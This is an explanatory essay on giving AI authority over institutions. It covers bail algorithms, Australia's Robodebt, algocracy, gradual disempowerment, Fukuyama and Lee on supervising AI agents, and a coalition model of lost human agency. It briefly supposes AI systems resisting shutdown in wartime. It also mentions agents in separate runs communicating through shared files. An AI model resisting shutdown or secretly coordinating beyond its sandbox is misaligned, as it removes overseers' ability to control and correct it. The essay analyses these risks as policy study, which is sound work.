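States can have reasons to overstate or understate human control. An army that uses autonomous weapons would usually want to claim that a person decided, to avoid blame for unlawful deaths. A leader who wants to coerce a rival might claim that no person decides, even if one does. Inspectors looking for a hidden automatic launch system would also have to consider that a state might be pretending to have one.

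Intelligence can help with both, since human sources and intercepted messages may show how a system works. But a government that relies on them can rarely publish its proof. Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates are also easier to check than the role of its operator. If a treaty confined such weapons to the open sea, using one to strike a city would break it, whatever the operator's role.

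## The argument over giving AI authority over institutions

The general argument over AI and institutions is about who should make the millions of ordinary decisions that courts, tax offices, banks and hospitals make every day. Supporters of automation think software could make many of them better than officials do. Some critics answer that people have a right to decisions they can understand and contest. Others worry that institutions that no longer need people will gradually stop serving them.

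### The record of automated decisions

One argument for software, which Albania's prime minister made for Diella, is that it has no friends to favour. Software is also fast and applies the same rule to every case. Even critics accept much of this. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher points out that tax agencies are short of staff, and that software can search financial records for patterns and recommend whom to audit. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though he adds that programmers can build bias into the code.

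The best-known measurement comes from bail decisions in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict that risk from the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

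Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached New York judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore take the people whom lenient judges had released, let the program pick which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and compare the results. They estimated that the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

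That was a simulation. In practice, judges usually see the algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of the judges it studied made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% made better ones. Letting every judge overrule the algorithm therefore reduced accuracy overall, although a few judges evidently had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

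Large language models allow similar tests of legal reasoning. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that had already been used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's ruling fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not, while the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Prompting it to act more like a human judge made no difference. On a strict view of the job, the model did what judges are supposed to do. But the case had no agreed right answer, so the result is better evidence that the model is consistent than that it judges well. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

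In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software consistently applied a bad rule. The government used the scheme from 2015 to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year, so the software divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag A$13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits. She then had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing. Staff had previously done much of this checking themselves. Automating it let the government send about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it used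 to send in a year.

In 2021 a federal judge wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the law.

Robodebt used a formula and no AI, and a current language model would probably have spotted the flaw if asked. The more important difference from the bail study is that Kleinberg and colleagues could check predictions against what defendants actually did, whereas nobody tested Robodebt's debts against enough real payslips before the letters went out. Many public decisions cannot be checked this way. Officials may never learn whether a refugee's story was true or whether a family would have coped without a social worker, so a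 program that decided such cases badly could go on doing so for years.

### Understanding and contesting a decision

Danaher's main objection would apply even to accurate software. He calls a system of government an algocracy if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. The word describes something that already exists in part, and it does not mean that computers have seized power. His argument is short:

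1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy is the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. Some philosophers judge it only by results, and others only by whether the procedure treats people properly. Danaher thinks both views have absurd consequences. If only results mattered, courts could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a respectful hearing would excuse a decision that everyone could see would end badly. He thinks both results and procedure matter, so he has to weigh what people lose in understanding against what they gain in better decisions.

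Danaher adapted the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepted that experts might make better decisions, but held that a government must be able to justify its power with reasons that ordinary people can follow. Danaher expects algorithms to meet this requirement less well than experts do, and illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. The company's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so toys may sit next to kitchen pans. This saves space and time, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

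A citizen might know that a tax algorithm looks for evasion but not why it picked her. Danaher thinks she should be able to learn more, because respecting people as equals means letting them scrutinise the factors that count against them. Secrecy laws often prevent this scrutiny. Machine learning makes it harder, since even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result, and most systems consist of many programs that different people wrote at different times. Some might object that the programmers hold the real power. Danaher replies that the systems may become too complex for the programmers to understand, and that rule by programmers would be no more legitimate.

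Robodebt complicates this argument because its formula, a division by 26, was easy to understand. Its victims needed a notice that explained the calculation and a rule that the government must prove a debt before collecting it. Better tools for interpreting machine learning would not have provided either. Human decisions can also be opaque. A judge may set bail after a hearing of a few minutes and give hardly any reasons, so Danaher's first premise would also count against a fair amount of government that uses no software. That does not refute the premise, but it means AI should be compared with the officials a country actually has.

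Danaher thinks these systems are too beneficial for governments to dismantle. He considers four ways of keeping people involved, from human review to joining people's minds to machines. He doubts that any one would be enough, though some combination might be.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) also warns that decisions millions of people once made in their own ways could come to depend on a handful of models from a few companies. Voters can remove a president who they think takes too many risks, but they can't vote out a model, and they may not even know what it did.

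### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, simply because AI takes over more and more of the work inside institutions. The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human preferences today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
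2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already profit from some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Losses of influence in one area make losses in the others worse.
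6. If the losses mount up together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

People can influence a ruler who depends on them. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and soldiers with relatives in the crowd may refuse. A ruler with enough autonomous drones doesn't face that risk. Soldiers could lose this influence without any change in the law, because no constitution gave it to them. Taxes give people similar influence, since a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated.

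The claim that institutions serve people today can be challenged. Gilens and Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted, and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that people have some influence to lose, but if Gilens and Page are right, that influence is smaller than many people assume. The finding also suggests that votes alone are a weak protection, which makes institutions' dependence on ordinary people more important.

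Oil provides a rough test of the idea that states serve people because they need them, since a government with large oil revenues needs less from its taxpayers. Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally push them towards dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so a state with strong institutions may go on serving people whose taxes it needs less. But the evidence from oil can't settle the matter, because Norway still needed Norwegians to run its schools, offices and army, and the argument about AI assumes that the state would no longer need people for this work either.

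*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) stresses that handing power to algorithmic systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. It concedes that the risk may be too small to concern any single party, which is how a group can reach a result that none of its members chose.

The economic pressure to replace people could be strong. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what happens if companies can copy capable AI workers and build hardware for them until another copy no longer pays for itself. Competition could then push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to live on. People who owned shares or land would still have an income, but most people live mainly on their wages.

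It is harder to judge whether losses spread from one area to another. They could spread if companies replaced workers, because the state would then collect less from wages and more from a few AI companies, which would gain influence over the law. Those companies' systems might also write much of what voters read, so voters would hear fewer objections. But a state that still responded to voters could tax the companies, break them up or pay everyone an income out of their profits. Kulveit and colleagues show that the areas are connected. The connections alone don't determine whether a loss in one area spreads to the others or is corrected by them.

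*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models one way the damage might happen. It starts from the observation that people who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. An agent that gives good personal advice saves them the effort, and the shared stock of knowledge stops growing. In the model, if people readily give up the effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge collapses, even though each person's immediate decisions improve. More accurate advice can therefore do more harm. This result is theoretical, and how easily real people stop learning has to be measured.

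*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) describes a similar decline inside civic institutions, arguing that AI undermines their expertise, cuts decision-making short, and replaces the human contact that keeps people committed to a shared purpose. It concludes that deploying AI immediately gives an institution a "half-life". That is too sweeping, since a court that uses software to schedule hearings has not begun to decay. The concern about contact is more convincing in a case like Robodebt, where the people who received letters often needed somebody to talk to.

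The last claim, that the loss would be permanent, needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four steps and insists that each requires its own evidence: authority is transferred, people's influence erodes, they lose any realistic way to restore it, and their disempowerment becomes permanent. Humans may delegate much of their work and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Evidence that an agency automates most of its work would therefore establish only the start of the sequence. Anyone who expects the later steps to follow also has to explain why the government could not hire people again.

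### Fukuyama and Lee on supervision

In *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama explains why he thinks people will give AI too much authority. Every organisation has to delegate, because subordinates often know things their superiors don't and have to react quickly. He says the best armies give their junior officers a lot of freedom. But more autonomy for the agent means less control for the principal, and no organisation can maximise both. AI agents will know more than the people they act for and react much faster, so he expects the temptation to delegate to grow.

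Organisations control human subordinates by setting rules beforehand, reviewing their work afterwards, and choosing whom to appoint and dismiss. Fukuyama thinks rules and review can also work for AI, since people can restrict an agent to narrow tasks and reprogram it after mistakes. He is much less confident about appointment, which he considers the most effective control. A manager can pick a deputy whose judgement and loyalty she trusts, but nobody can yet pick an AI system that way, because its abilities emerge from training and its makers don't fully understand them.

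Fukuyama's example is Barings, an old British bank that gave a young trader, Nick Leeson, too much authority and went bankrupt in 1995 when his bets failed. Other banks tightened their controls. He doubts that people could always recover from a similar mistake with AI. In a war, for instance, a government might let its AI systems resist being shut down by the enemy, and then find that it could not shut them down either.

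The journalist Timothy Lee takes the opposite view in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). He was responding to a 2024 paper in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that did. Lee thinks this warning overlooks the ways people already supervise one another.

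Organisations give an employee the key to her own office but not to everyone else's. Lee points out that this principle, called least privilege, is easier to apply to AI agents than to people, because an organisation can create a separate copy for each task and give it only what that task needs. The copy works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the user can delete it and try again if the result is bad. A good result goes through tests and review by an experienced person, and is perhaps released to 1% of customers first. Companies outside software take similar precautions, such as requiring blueprints before they build a factory. On this view, people can leave the individual steps to agents and keep the larger decisions for themselves.

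Lee is right that limiting access avoids the hopeless job of approving every step, and the rules for narrow grants of authority between agents develop the same idea. But he still has to show that copies stay separate. That separation failed in the Hugging Face incident, where agents in separate runs communicated through shared files. He could reply that those files were a lapse in least privilege. That is probably true, but his case then depends on organisations applying least privilege without such lapses.

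He would also have to show that reviewers can keep up with the agents' work. Lee expected programmers to spend more time reviewing code once agents wrote it, but at the software company that ordered a doubling of output, there was more work than reviewers could oversee. A software company can usually go back to an earlier version of its code, but a public authority that has wrongly evicted a family can't restore what the family lost.

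Fukuyama needs evidence that pressure to delegate defeats safeguards in general. Barings is an awkward example, since its collapse led other banks to take back control. The war in Ukraine is a better one, since both sides use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit permission, partly because their operators may lose contact with them. The two arguments may therefore suit different institutions. An office that has time to wait for a reviewer can follow Lee's advice, but an army under attack often doesn't have that time and can't undo the result.

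### Three ways to lose a committee

Disputes about gradual loss would be easier to settle if somebody could measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to do so using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A decisive coalition is a group within a decision-making body that can settle the outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. They describe three ways these can change: people lose their seats, AI systems gain seats, or AI systems decide which options the members see.

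In a five-person council committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

Suppose first that the council automates two members' work and abolishes their seats. Three people remain, and any two of them can settle a vote, so there are only three minimal coalitions. If the council keeps abolishing seats until one member is left, that person decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux call this process human disenfranchisement. Robodebt was an example outside a committee, because the staff who used to check a person's income before claiming a debt no longer took part.

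In AI enfranchisement, the committee keeps its five seats but gives some to AI systems. The table shows the number of minimal three-member coalitions by membership.

| Seats held by AI | Only humans | Humans and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing one person on a five-member body with an AI cuts the number of possible all-human, three-member majorities from ten to four. With two AI members, only one is left, and it requires all three people to agree. If both AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they win whenever the people disagree. That happens in three votes out of four if each person independently is equally likely to vote yes or no. Kazakhstan's SKAI, which holds one of eight seats, has far less influence than such a pair.

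With a third AI seat, people can no longer decide anything unless at least one AI member agrees. If the three AI members always vote alike, they form the only minimal coalition that matters. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends in the same state, with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This isn't alarming by itself, since a jury that has to be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors. Whether people have lost control depends on the coalition's size and membership, so the three measures have to be read together.

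Agenda control leaves all five seats with people. Suppose the committee can pay for a clinic, a library or a swimming pool, and its members rank them like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Clinic | Library | Pool |
| Two | Library | Pool | Clinic |
| One | Pool | Clinic | Library |

A five-member committee is choosing between a pool, a clinic and a library. Software prepares the papers and drops one option as impractical, and the committee votes on the other two. If the software drops the pool, the clinic beats the library by three votes to two. If it drops the clinic, the library beats the pool by four to one. If it drops the library, the pool beats the clinic by three to two. The software therefore decides the winner by choosing which option to drop, even though the minutes record a free vote by all five members.

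I chose these rankings to make the effect as strong as possible.
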